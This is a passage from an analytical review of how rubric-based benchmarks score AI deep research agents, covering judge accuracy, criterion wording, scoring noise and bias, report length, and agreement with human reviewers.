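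Settling disagreements in the rubric rather than during grading still has advantages. Anyone can read a published rubric, see that distillation is worth a third of the points, and object, whereas an expert who prefers report A may never give a reason. Rubric writers also have to settle each disagreement only once per question, not once per report. But the specialists who write or approve the criteria then decide for everyone who uses the benchmark, and if only two or three people worked on each rubric, another group might well have chosen differently.

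## Controlled experiments: changing the wording, number and source of criteria

Controlled experiments can change one thing about the criteria while keeping the agents' reports the same, so they can show more about what makes a rubric reliable than comparisons between benchmarks can. Researchers have run a few such experiments, varying the wording, number or source of criteria.

### Examples and expansions

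Sharma and colleagues tested two changes to the wording of the ResearchRubrics criteria. Many of these criteria contain a short list of examples, such as the American laws in the criterion on social media. In one test, a model deleted only the examples. In the other, a model expanded each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, adding definitions, examples and anything that seemed to be missing. A judge then applied the original criteria and both modified versions to the same reports. The table gives the judge's macro F1 for each version, measured against the human annotators' verdicts.

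| Verdicts | Reports from | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Yes or no | Google | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Yes or no | OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| With half credit | Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| With half credit | Google | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| With half credit | OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

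The examples added between 1.2 and 3.6 points, and the expansion removed between 15.0 and 21.6. The middle column matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main comparison of judges, so the experiment seems to have used only that model.

Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria, and they conclude that clarity comes "from precision rather than elaboration". A change in meaning is very plausible, but it makes their conclusion harder to establish. The paper doesn't mention any new human verdicts for the reworded criteria, so the judge was probably applying the expanded criteria while the annotators had applied the original ones.

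For example, a model might expand the invented criterion "Compares the lifetime costs of the two kinds of bus" to require purchase price, energy, maintenance, battery replacement and resale value. A report that covers only the first three meets the original criterion, and the annotator marks it as met. The judge reads the longer version and correctly marks it as not met. The experiment counts this as a disagreement, although neither made a mistake.

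This would also explain why the drop is so large. The judge's agreement on the expanded criteria is close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give if yes and no verdicts were equally common. It seems unlikely that a capable model became that bad at reading. Detail from a model also may not be harmful in itself. A model drafted the detailed criteria in DeepResearch Bench II, and the same judge still reached about 92% accuracy. There, people and the judge presumably marked the reports against the same text. To settle the question for ResearchRubrics, people would have to mark some reports again using the expanded criteria.

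The result for examples needs the same caution. The annotators seem to have used criteria with examples, so a judge without examples had less information than the people it was supposed to match. Still, one would expect the gain, because an example is part of the expected answer and so makes a coarse criterion slightly more self-contained.

### Strict instructions and vague rules

Peng and colleagues kept the criteria the same and changed the judge's instructions. In the strict version, they told the judge to pass a report only if it covered the criterion explicitly and completely. In the flexible version, they told it to accept any wording with the same meaning. On deep research reports, the strict version changed the balanced accuracy of six models by between −4.0 and +1.0 points, and the flexible one by between −2.5 and +2.4. These tests used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 320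 deep research criteria, so changes of a point or two may be noise. Neither version helped all the models, so there may be no single best instruction.

RubricAtlas, the financial research benchmark, allows a rougher comparison between specific criteria and general rules. A judge uses the specific criteria to check, for example, whether a report compares a company with named competitors, and the general rules to find flaws such as overstated claims about causes. Wang, Wang and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, apply both kinds to the same reports. The kappa between the models' verdicts was 0.71 on the specific criteria, but on the ten general rules the median was 0.16 and the highest 0.29. For the rule on whether sources are qualified to support a claim, DeepSeek flagged 341 places and GPT flagged 25, with only eight in common.

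A word like "overstated" leaves each judge to decide how much is too much, which probably explains some of the gap. The gap may also exist because looking for flaws is a different task from looking for content, because most of the flaws were rare, and because DeepSeek used less reasoning effort on the general rules than on the specific criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues mention all of these explanations but didn't test them separately.

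### More criteria reduce noise

If a judge gets 8% of its verdicts wrong, independently of one another, a rubric with more criteria gives a steadier score, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Under the share rule, the standard deviation of this noise is

noise = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ number of criteria)

In about two thirds of cases, the noise would be smaller than 5.3 points for an average ResearchRubrics task, which has 26 criteria, and smaller than 3.2 points for an average DeepResearch Bench II task, which has 71.

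Averaging over tasks also reduces the noise. Over the whole benchmark, the noise falls to about 0.5 points for ResearchRubrics, which has 2,593 criteria, and 0.3 points for DeepResearch Bench II, which has 9,430. This 0.2-point difference hardly matters. Long rubrics are therefore most useful for measuring how an agent did on one task, or in a field with only two or three tasks. They add little precision to an overall score that already averages over a hundred tasks.

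RubricAtlas has about 82 criteria per task. When DeepSeek judged 100 reports a second time, with slightly shorter wording for some criteria, the scores implied noise of about 4.1 points per report. If the errors are independent, this falls to 0.4 points for an agent's average over 98 tasks. The choice of tasks matters much more. It accounts for almost all of the uncertainty in the agents' averages, which have 95% intervals of about 4 points either way.

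More tasks would narrow those intervals, but they also have diminishing returns. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studies rankings on several agent benchmarks. Rankings based on 15 random tasks per benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and those based on 30 had a correlation of 0.98.

### Bias doesn't shrink

Not all mistakes cancel out. Suppose a report really meets 45% of its criteria, and the judge correctly passes 98% of these but also passes 20% of the criteria that the report doesn't meet. The expected score is

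0.98 × 45% + 0.20 × 55% = 44.1% + 11.0% = 55.1%

The report scores 55%, which is 10 points more than it deserves, even though the judge's 88% accuracy would look respectable in an agreement study. A longer rubric doesn't help if the judge's two error rates stay the same, because it only reduces the random variation around 55%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If *a* is the share of met criteria that the judge passes and *b* the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, then

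expected score = (a + b − 1) × true score + (1 − b)

With the figures above, *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.80, so the expected score is 0.78 times the true score plus 20 points. The expected score is too high when the true score is below about 91% and too low when it is above. The gaps between agents also shrink, so two agents with true scores of 40% and 50% would get about 51% and 59%.

If the judge makes these mistakes equally often for every agent, the ranking stays the same. This is roughly what happened in RubricAtlas. The GPT judge passed 48% of the criteria and the DeepSeek judge 56%, and GPT's scores were 8 points lower on average. Yet GPT reversed none of the 28 pairs of agents that DeepSeek separated by more than two points.

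However, a judge's error rates may differ between agents. Suppose two agents both have a true score of 45%, but the judge passes 20% of one agent's unmet criteria because it writes fluently, and only 10% of the other's. The fluent agent then gets 55% and the other just under 50%. The earlier comparison of two judges on ResearcherBench suggests that such differences exist, because the gap between the judges was much larger for OpenAI's agent than for Grok.

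Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the score by reversing the formula:

corrected score = (reported score + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

For the example, this gives (55.1 − 20) ÷ 0.78, or 45% again. Estimating *a* and *b* requires human verdicts on a sample of the criteria the judge marked. In one of their examples, with *a* at 0.9, *b* at 0.7 and a reported score of 30%, the 95% interval is still 10 points wide with about 200 human verdicts, even if the judge gives unlimited verdicts. ResearchRubrics already has about 7,800 human verdicts, so it could make this correction quite precisely for the three agents it studied.

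Correcting a model judge's scores with old error rates would be less safe for agents released later. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrected scores are not automatically trustworthy, and one risk is reusing the same estimates for several models to save on labelling. If newer agents write reports that are harder to judge, the old error rates may not apply to them. Someone would then have to pay for new human verdicts each time, which removes much of the advantage of a model judge.

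### The cost of judging a long rubric

A judge can check criteria one at a time or in batches. Small batches cost more because the judge rereads the whole report for each one. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and tested several batch sizes on the ten DeepResearch Bench II reports that people had marked.

| Criteria per batch | Cost per task | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.20 | 90.80% | 87.06% |
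| 80 | $0.21 | 91.47% | 88.36% |
| 50 | $0.25 | 91.75% | 89.57% |
| 10 | $0.48 | 92.29% | 89.37% |
| 5 | $0.83 | 90.39% | 85.66% |

They chose batches of 50, which had the best F1 at a moderate cost. But the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is under 2 points, or about 13 of some 700 verdicts, so the test doesn't clearly favour any size. It mainly shows that large batches don't lower accuracy much, at least with this judge.

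At $0.25 per task, marking one agent's reports on all 132 tasks costs about $33. By these figures, each extra batch adds about 4.5 cents, so marking every criterion separately would cost roughly $3.30 per task, or $440 for the benchmark. That is still far less than the cost of 400 hours of expert review, so most of the expense of having many criteria comes from writing and reviewing them.

Peng and colleagues had six judges assess one criterion at a time, which Li and colleagues didn't test, and compared the results with batches of two, three and four. On deep research reports, the effect of batching ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5, with losses in 14 of the 18 comparisons. If batching itself caused the losses, larger batches should do worse, but five of the six judges did worse with batches of three than with batches of four, so chance probably plays a large part. On records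 of programming agents at work, which are about seven times as long, most judges lost more than 20 points with batches of five. A builder whose agents write very long reports should therefore test batching before relying on it.

### Why 71 criteria may count as far fewer

The noise calculation assumed that the judge's errors are independent. This is unlikely when criteria overlap, because one misreading of a report can lead to several wrong verdicts. If, for illustration, the errors on any two criteria had a correlation of 0.05, the noise would be 8.0 points with 26 criteria and 6.8 with 71, and it would never fall below about 6.1 with any number of criteria. Even a small correlation can therefore remove much of the benefit of a longer rubric.

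The worked example about Peter van Mensch, where 38 of the 89 criteria each name one of his publications, is an extreme case. Suppose a report puts its bibliography in an appendix and the judge overlooks it. All 38 verdicts are then wrong together. If those verdicts always stand or fall as a group, the score is about as noisy as one from five independent criteria of equal weight:

89² ÷ (38² + 51) ≈ 5.3

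The other 51 criteria hardly help, because that single group determines so much of the score.

Aich and colleagues propose two tests for redundant criteria. The first is whether separate criteria give different information. The second is what would change if one of them were removed. If only the distribution of points would change, the criterion is redundant. They don't count a criterion as redundant just because it depends on another. For example, a report can't explain correctly how a drug works without discussing the drug, but the grader still learns something new from the explanation. The van Mensch titles are a borderline case, because each is a separate fact but removing one would change little except the points.

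Correlation between criteria can be harmless, because good reports tend to meet more criteria of every kind. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tries to separate this effect from overlap between criteria by estimating a single level of quality for each answer. On its datasets, which are for training models rather than testing research agents, quality explained between 73% and 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. The rest could come from criteria that assess the same thing.

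Broad scales overlap too. In the consulting benchmark, Asthana and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the five scales that experts used to grade 210 reports. Data integrity and execution precision had the highest correlation, 0.74. The team concludes that the scales probably measure only two or three underlying qualities. They still found each scale useful for deciding whether to accept a report, because a low grade on one can be enough to reject it.

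A scoring rule can limit how much overlapping criteria distort the score. RubricAtlas averages the criteria to score each required piece of analysis, averages the pieces to score each question, and takes a weighted average of the questions for the final score. Splitting one criterion into ten therefore doesn't change the question's weight. Under this rule, the 38 van Mensch titles could share the weight of one question about his publications.

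### One source report or thirty

*RubricAtlas*, from October 2026, gives the most direct evidence of what happens when a rubric depends on one expert report. Wang, Wang and colleagues sorted its 3,079 Chinese financial reports, from 64 institutions, into 99 research types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and create value. A typical type has 30 reports. Models then listed the questions each report answers and merged those that recur within a type, producing 921 shared questions with 8,160 criteria.

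One question about oil and gas producers is which capabilities give a company an advantage over its competitors and whether the advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports of this type address it, each about a different company. An agent's report must name the capabilities with figures, compare the company with named competitors, and discuss what could preserve or erode its lead. It gets no credit for the comparison if it uses an industry average instead.

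A single report covers only about half of its type's questions, but experts don't necessarily disagree about the other half. Reports that introduce or follow a company cover 73% of the questions, while those that look back at past events cover 33%, partly because they have a different purpose. Length also matters, since the longest third of the reports cover 63% and the shortest third 50%.

The main experiment uses ten agents' reports on 98 tasks, each a request based on one of the expert reports. Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored the agents on all the questions for the type, then only on those that the task's source report covers. They kept the judge's verdicts the same, so only the choice of questions could change the result.

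To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of agents and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The ranking based on source reports had a tau of 0.60 with the full ranking, so of the 45 possible pairs among the ten agents, about 36 kept their order and nine reversed. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average.

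Any smaller set of questions would change the results somewhat, so the team also tried random sets. Some matched the source report in number of questions. Others also matched its mix of rarer questions and "consensus" questions, which most reports of a type address. The mix matters because agents do better on consensus questions, which make up 71% of the questions in the source reports and 55% of all questions.

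| Questions used for scoring | Change in score | Tau with the full ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the task's source report | +10.5 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Random, same number | +1.2 | 0.81 | about 4 |
| Random, same number and mix | +5.6 | 0.74 | about 6 |

The effect on scores is convincing because none of 200 random sets with the same number and mix of criteria raised scores by more than 8.6 points. The rest of the increase most likely occurs because a request based on a report leads agents towards the analyses in that report.

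The effect on the ranking is less certain. The tau of 0.60 is lower than the average of 0.74 for random sets with the same mix, but 5% of those sets had a tau of 0.56 or less, so chance could explain the difference. Nine of the 45 pairs were also within a point of each other in the full ranking, and such pairs reverse easily. Relying on one report does change the ranking, but much of the change may come from having fewer questions and a different mix.

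The team then drew reports at random to see how many a builder would need.

| Reports drawn per type | Questions covered | Tau with the full ranking | Tau for equally many random questions | Draws with a different winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% |

Questions from ten reports reproduce nearly all of the full ranking, partly because the full set, drawn from about 30 reports, includes those ten. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out for smaller sets of tasks, agreement with a full ranking shows how much information the smaller set keeps, not whether the full ranking is right. When Wang, Wang and colleagues split the reports of each type into two random, non-overlapping halves, the two rankings had a tau of 0.84 and always had the same winner.

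With ten source reports per task, DeepResearch Bench II would need 1,320 openly licensed articles instead of 132. Ten expert reviews may not exist for topics such as sense amplifiers or Peter van Mensch, whereas financial analysts write the same kind of report about many companies. Three reports per task would be more realistic, and in RubricAtlas three were enough to determine the winner.

The 10.5-point figure can't be assumed to hold for DeepResearch Bench II. RubricAtlas doesn't require particular conclusions, but DeepResearch Bench II's rubrics contain one article's findings, so reports that reach other findings also lose points. That could lower scores by more than the match between task and source raises them.

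### What else the RubricAtlas team checked

Another experiment tested whether the judges notice when an analysis is missing. Wang, Wang and colleagues took 30 agents' reports and deleted every passage that answered one chosen question. On the 27 questions that remained in the final benchmark, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek as the judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT. Scores on questions whose passages were untouched moved by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges re-marked an unchanged report. The judges therefore respond to the content that answers each question. Scores may have stayed above zero because other passages still answered part of the question.

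The human check is weaker. The first author, a graduate student in finance who helped design the benchmark, marked 300 verdicts without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with DeepSeek on 74% and with GPT on 72%. These figures understate normal agreement, because a third of the sample were cases where the two models disagreed. More worryingly, the author thought the report met 22% of the criteria that both models had marked as not met. The judges may share a tendency to miss relevant content, which would not be visible from their agreement with each other.

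The author also checked 297 cases in which a question from an expert report had been merged into a shared one, and found that 78% of the merges were faithful, 15% were partly faithful and 7% were wrong. Imperfect merging would introduce errors into some of the estimates of how much each report covers. No independent expert checked either sample.

The source experiments are also limited because they select from a fixed set of questions. They don't test writing a new rubric from a single report, which is how DeepResearch Bench II built its rubrics. A model working from one report might have chosen different questions or worded them differently. All the reports are also in Chinese and about finance, where analysts follow fairly standard formats. In history or philosophy, two experts might share fewer questions, and a single source could matter more.

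A question that recurs in many reports isn't necessarily important. The benchmark's builders chose to give rarer questions twice the weight of consensus ones. Scoring only the consensus questions puts GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The resulting ranking has a tau of 0.60 with the main ranking, the same as when scoring relies on the source report. Collecting more reports reduces any one expert's influence, but someone still has to decide which questions matter most.

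### Longer reports score higher

Longer reports tend to get higher scores. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was between 0.20 and 0.28 for the reports of Google's and OpenAI's agents and lower for Perplexity's. The pattern also holds between agents, as Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words and scored highest, while Perplexity's averaged 1,800 and scored lowest. Sharma and colleagues suggest that longer reports cover more criteria, but they accept that the judge may also favour length. They call for an experiment that varies length while keeping the content the same.

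*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how misleading the correlation between length and score can be. Among answers to the same question, the median correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's and had almost the same average score (0.868, against 0.875 for the shorter answers). Longer answers to the same question covered more criteria, while the difference in length between the families was a matter of style. These answers were only a few hundred characters long, though, so a judge could easily read every word.

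For full reports, the padding test in *RubricAtlas* comes closest to the experiment Sharma and colleagues wanted. In the main results, a report twice as long scored about 6 points higher with DeepSeek as the judge and 4 points higher with GPT. Wang, Wang and colleagues then padded 30 reports, either by inserting 40% more text from an unrelated field or by repeating paragraphs. If length itself raised scores, a 40% increase should have added about 3 points with DeepSeek and 2 with GPT.

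| Padding | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | +1.1 (−0.9 to +3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to +3.0) |
| Repeated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to +2.1) |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. All four estimates are smaller than would be expected if the judge rewarded length, which supports the view that long reports score well because they contain more substance. But most of the intervals include the expected values, so the test rules out only a large reward for padding. The test also didn't include the padding an agent would be most likely to produce, which is empty text on the right topic. A judge might easily mistake a vague paragraph about competition for a comparison with competitors.

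The way a benchmark scores reports may also affect how much length helps. For *DEER*, a judge rated 800 reports on five aspects of quality, and length had almost no correlation with the average rating, either overall or within most of the 50 tasks. When a benchmark instead checks for a list of required content, each extra page is another chance to meet a criterion. Under the share rule, pages that meet no criterion don't lower the score unless another criterion penalises them, even though they give the reader more to get through.

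Judges can also score long reports differently. In RubricAtlas, the gap between DeepSeek's and GPT's scores was larger for agents that wrote more, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. Either DeepSeek scores long reports too high or GPT misses some of their content. The gap was 0.9 points larger than average for Claude, which wrote the longest reports, and 1.4 points smaller than average for Kimi K3, which wrote the shortest. These differences are small, but so was Claude's lead over GLM, at 2.0 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 1.0 with GPT.

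## What agents' scores show about the benchmarks

In the first published results of four recent benchmarks, the best agent missed between 30% and 55% of the available points.

| Benchmark | Published | Best agent | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | November 2025 | Google | 67.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| DeepResearch Bench II | January 2026 | OpenAI (o3) | 45.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
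| DRACO | February 2026 | Perplexity, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| LifeSearch | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Weaker agents don't explain the low score on DeepResearch Bench II, because newer agents also score lower on it than on ResearchRubrics. In Liu's results, the research agents in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored between 46% and 49% on DeepResearch Bench II and between 64% and 75% on ResearchRubrics. These results don't prove that DeepResearch Bench II sets harder research tasks, because the two benchmarks also use different kinds of criteria, weights and judges, and any of these can lower a score without making the research harder.

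Builders also partly determine the launch score by revising tasks that prove too easy, as the *DRACO* team did and as Wang and colleagues did for LifeSearch. If the *DRACO* team had revised every task on which Perplexity's agent scored above 80%, rather than 90%, the launch score would probably have been lower, even though users' requests would have been the same.

### How the mix of criteria sets the total

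Recall criteria make up about three quarters of an average rubric in DeepResearch Bench II. In the launch results from Li and colleagues, OpenAI's agent met 40.0% of the recall criteria, 49.9% of the analysis criteria and 89.2% of the presentation criteria. Weighting these by the average number of criteria of each kind gives

(52.9 × 40.0 + 12.8 × 49.9 + 5.7 × 89.2) ÷ 71.4 ≈ 45.7

which is close to the published 45.4%, an average over tasks. If each kind of criterion counted for a third of the score, the same reports would get 59.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agent would then get 60.0% and take first place, although no verdict would have changed.

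The agents' high presentation scores in DeepResearch Bench II seem to show that they are good at adding the requested tables and headings, but not that people enjoy reading their reports. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the presentation criteria mostly concern formatting and layout. All four agents in Liu's comparison scored 23 to 28 points lower on the communication criteria in ResearchRubrics, which cover things like clarity and tone. Claude's agent, for example, got 81% for presentation and 53% for communication.

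Low recall scores can be misleading too. One task asks for a review of research from before June 2023 on how generative AI affects work, followed by a table of studies. Liu describes LongCat-DeepResearch's report, which is 121,366 characters long and includes a trial in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot. The report met none of the recall criteria and scored 11.43%. The rubric required particular studies that it omitted, such as one comparing doctors' and a chatbot's answers to patients on a public forum. The same agent scored 89.29% on the portfolio management task. The two reports may well have differed in quality, but the 78-point gap probably also reflects how closely the agent's choice of studies matched each source article's.

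The experts' weights matter less, at least in DRACO. Counting every criterion equally didn't change the order of the seven systems. It raised the score of Perplexity's agent from 70.5% to 72.8% and that of the weakest agent from 41.9% to 48.0%.

### The same reports under three judges

The *DRACO* team had three models mark the same reports, which shows how much of a score can depend on the judge.

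| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity, on Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Google | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

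The winner's score ranges from 50.4% to 75.5%, a wider spread than that of the four benchmarks' launch scores, excluding DeepResearch Bench II. Repeated runs with the same judge differed by less than a point, so random variation doesn't explain the range.

The top four systems in *DRACO* kept their ranking across judges, but the paper's claim of a stable ranking doesn't hold for OpenAI's o3 agent, which scored 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini as the judge and 9.3 points below it with Claude as the judge. Switching the judge from Gemini to Claude raised the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points and Google's agent by 2, and lowered the o3 agent's by 3. Claude may overrate its own style of writing, or Gemini may underrate it. Either way, developers' later DRACO results with Claude as the judge aren't comparable with Perplexity's 70.5%.

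### Newer scores on older benchmarks

| Benchmark | Launch score | Newer score | What changed besides the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 48.9 | 56.0 | judge is now GPT-5.5 |
| ResearchRubrics | 67.7 | 79.8 | no half credit |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 45.4 | 51.4 | judge is now GPT-5.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 45.4 | 56.1 | two fewer tasks |

LongCat-DeepResearch, from September 2026, scored the 79.8% and the 51.4%. The 56.0% was the top score on the official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard that month, and the 56.1% is the highest score on Mercor's leaderboard for the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

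ResearchRubrics gives the clearest evidence of progress, because Liu kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. LongCat's 79.8% comes from yes-or-no verdicts, so it should be compared with Google's launch score without half credit, which was 61.5%. By that comparison, the best score rose by about 18 points, not the 12 implied by the table.

GPT-5.5, the new judge on DeepResearch Bench II, seems to be stricter than the old one. The official leaderboard has new scores for five agents from the launch, and all five are lower than before, though the agents' order didn't change. OpenAI's agent fell from 45.4% to 43.0% and Perplexity's from 38.6% to 33.7%. Part of the drop may be because the new evaluation used only text and ignored images in Word documents. Presentation scores fell most for four of the five agents, which would fit this explanation. LongCat leads OpenAI's launch agent by 8.4 points on the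 new scores, but the gap would be 6.0 points using OpenAI's launch score.

The two tasks missing from Mercor's leaderboard matter much less. Dropping them would have raised the average of OpenAI's agent from 45.4% to 46.1% if it had scored zero on both, or lowered it to 44.6% if it had scored 100% on both. So they explain less than one of the 10.7 points between the launch score and 56.1%. A different judge could explain more of that difference.

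Changes like these move a score by a few points, but the best agents have improved by more than that, so it is safe to conclude that agents have got better at these tests. A lead of one or two points between results from different dates means little, however. Comparisons within a single table also need caution. LongCat leads ChatGPT's agent by only 0.3 points on DeepResearch Bench, and Liu's scores don't always cover the same tasks for every agent. In another of Liu's experiments, a report gained credit after editing, although most of the newly credited facts were already in the draft.

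Companies retire their models, so a builder cannot always avoid the problem by keeping the same judge. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the ResearchRubrics method with the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the preview version that the benchmark specifies. An old judge may also be less reliable than a new one. A better solution is to keep the old reports and have each new judge mark them again, as the DeepResearch Bench II leaderboard does.

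Re-marking can also help test for bias. On DeepResearch Bench, Google's agent led OpenAI's by 1.9 points when Gemini was the judge. On the leaderboard with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the entry for Google's agent leads the entry for OpenAI's by 2.1 points. Gemini's judging therefore probably didn't create the lead, though its criteria still could have.

### How much headroom remains

The best scores are 20 points below the maximum on ResearchRubrics, 37 on LifeSearch and 44 on DeepResearch Bench II, but some of those points may be impossible to earn. A source article for DeepResearch Bench II could miss up to 10% of the recall or analysis criteria and still pass the builders' check. The original judge also got about 8% of verdicts wrong, so even a perfect report would probably lose a few points.

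On DeepResearch Bench, the formula that compares each report with a reference sets a much lower ceiling. If the judge gave the reference 8 points out of 10, a perfect report would score

10 ÷ (10 + 8) = 55.6%

The highest achievable score depends on the marks the references get, but 56% may already be close to it. DeepResearch Bench could therefore be nearly saturated even though its leading score looks low.

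LifeSearch probably has more room for improvement. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored above 50% overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks, averaged over three runs. Wang and colleagues ran these tests in August 2026, and ChatGPT's research agent has since moved to GPT-6, so the best available agent would probably do better now.

Agents can also gain points without a better model. In Liu's tests, an older LongCat model scored 33.1% on DeepResearch Bench II when it researched the question and then wrote the report directly, and 48.7% when several copies planned, researched and wrote separate sections. Replacing the model with the current one added only 2.7 points. On ResearchRubrics, using several copies added 11.6 points and the new model added 7.9. DeepResearch Bench II seems particularly to reward wide searching and long reports, which makes sense for a test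 that mostly checks recall. Liu admits that reports written by several copies can be long, dense or repetitive.

### LifeSearch's ranking against people's

A benchmark's scores should agree with what people think of the reports. For LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues had annotators rank anonymous reports from seven agents on 15 Chinese and 15 English tasks, 210 reports in all. The annotators considered accuracy, completeness and formatting.

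| Agent | Rank from people | Rank from the rubrics, same study | Score on all 203 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 2 | 56.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 3 | 3 | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 4 | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 6 | 41.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 7 | 37.1% |
| Hy3 | 7 | 5 | 38.9% |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. It comes from the difference *d* between each agent's two ranks:

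1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*) = 1 − 6 × 6 ÷ 336 = 0.89

The rubric and human rankings put 19 of the 21 pairs of agents in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Both disagreements involve Hy3, which is two ranks higher in the rubric ranking. Tencent makes Hy3 and also built LifeSearch.

The correlation of 0.89 is good evidence that the rubrics separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is based on only seven agents. The 210 reports make each agent's rank more reliable without increasing that sample size. By the usual approximation, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

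The choice of agents also made agreement easier. The study left out the four models that score between 46.9% and 49.7% in the full results, but included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which score far above the rest. Where agents were closer, their order by rubric score depended on the tasks. Kimi-K3 scores higher than Doubao across all 203 tasks but scored lower on the 30 in the study. The study supports LifeSearch's broad ranking, but it can't confirm a lead of two or three points.

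### CompareDR: three scoring methods against one reviewer

A benchmark can rank agents correctly even if it gives many individual reports the wrong score. Wu and colleagues tested the scores more closely, using pairs of reports on the same question. They took 40 tasks from earlier benchmarks and sampled two pairs of reports for each. A reviewer who didn't know which agents had written the reports chose the better one in each pair or called a tie. Wu and colleagues then checked how often several scoring methods matched the reviewer's judgment.

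For the benchmarks' own methods, they scored each pair by the rules of the benchmark its task came from. They scored 12 pairs by the rules of DeepResearch Bench, 44 by those of DeepResearch Bench II and 24 by those of ResearchRubrics, and they report one combined figure for all three.

| Method | Same choice as the reviewer | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three benchmarks' own methods, combined | 51 of 80 | 63.75% | 52.5–73.75 |
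| OpenRS, where a model writes new criteria for each pair | 63 of 80 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.5 |
| A model reads both reports and chooses | 67 of 80 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25 |
| CompareDR's own method | 69 of 80 | 86.25% | 77.5–93.75 |

CompareDR scores some qualities for each report alone and others by comparing the two. It matched the reviewer on two more pairs than a model that just reads both reports, a difference well within chance. The benchmarks' own methods matched the reviewer on 16 fewer pairs than that model, and the intervals don't overlap. So 80 pairs are enough to show that these older methods agreed with this reviewer less often than a direct comparison did.

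The data aren't enough to rank the three benchmarks. If each method's true agreement were about 64%, the margin of error would be roughly ±14 points for DeepResearch Bench II, ±19 for ResearchRubrics and ±27 for DeepResearch Bench. Even with separate figures for each method, one that looked 15 points better than another might be no better.

Another weakness of the sample is that one member of the project team made all the choices, which more pairs wouldn't fix. Several team members work for Meituan, whose LongCat agent is one of those compared, though the reports were anonymous. A second reviewer might have chosen differently in many cases. Agreement between experts was only 71.4% in the study by Lv and colleagues, which makes 64% less alarming, though 71.4% isn't an upper limit for CompareDR because the pairs in that study were probably closer in quality.

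The reviewer called seven pairs a tie, and CompareDR's method recognised none of them. On macro F1, which here gives ties as much weight as wins for either report, CompareDR's method scored 0.60 and the benchmarks' own methods scored 0.59. The weakness of the benchmarks' methods is therefore in choosing a winner when the reviewer saw one.

Lists of criteria can apparently do much better than 64% at identifying which of two reports the reviewer preferred. Wu and colleagues tried a version of their method that only scores each report separately, mainly on whether it does what the task asks and supports its claims. It agreed with the reviewer on 77.5% of the pairs, and most of CompareDR's criteria are adapted from the original rubrics. The new version also had a newer judge for many of the tasks, a five-point scale and some checks of outside sources, any of which may have helped. The direct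 comparison had an advantage too, because the model used the same five dimensions of quality that the reviewer had read about.

### Edits that the older scores hardly register

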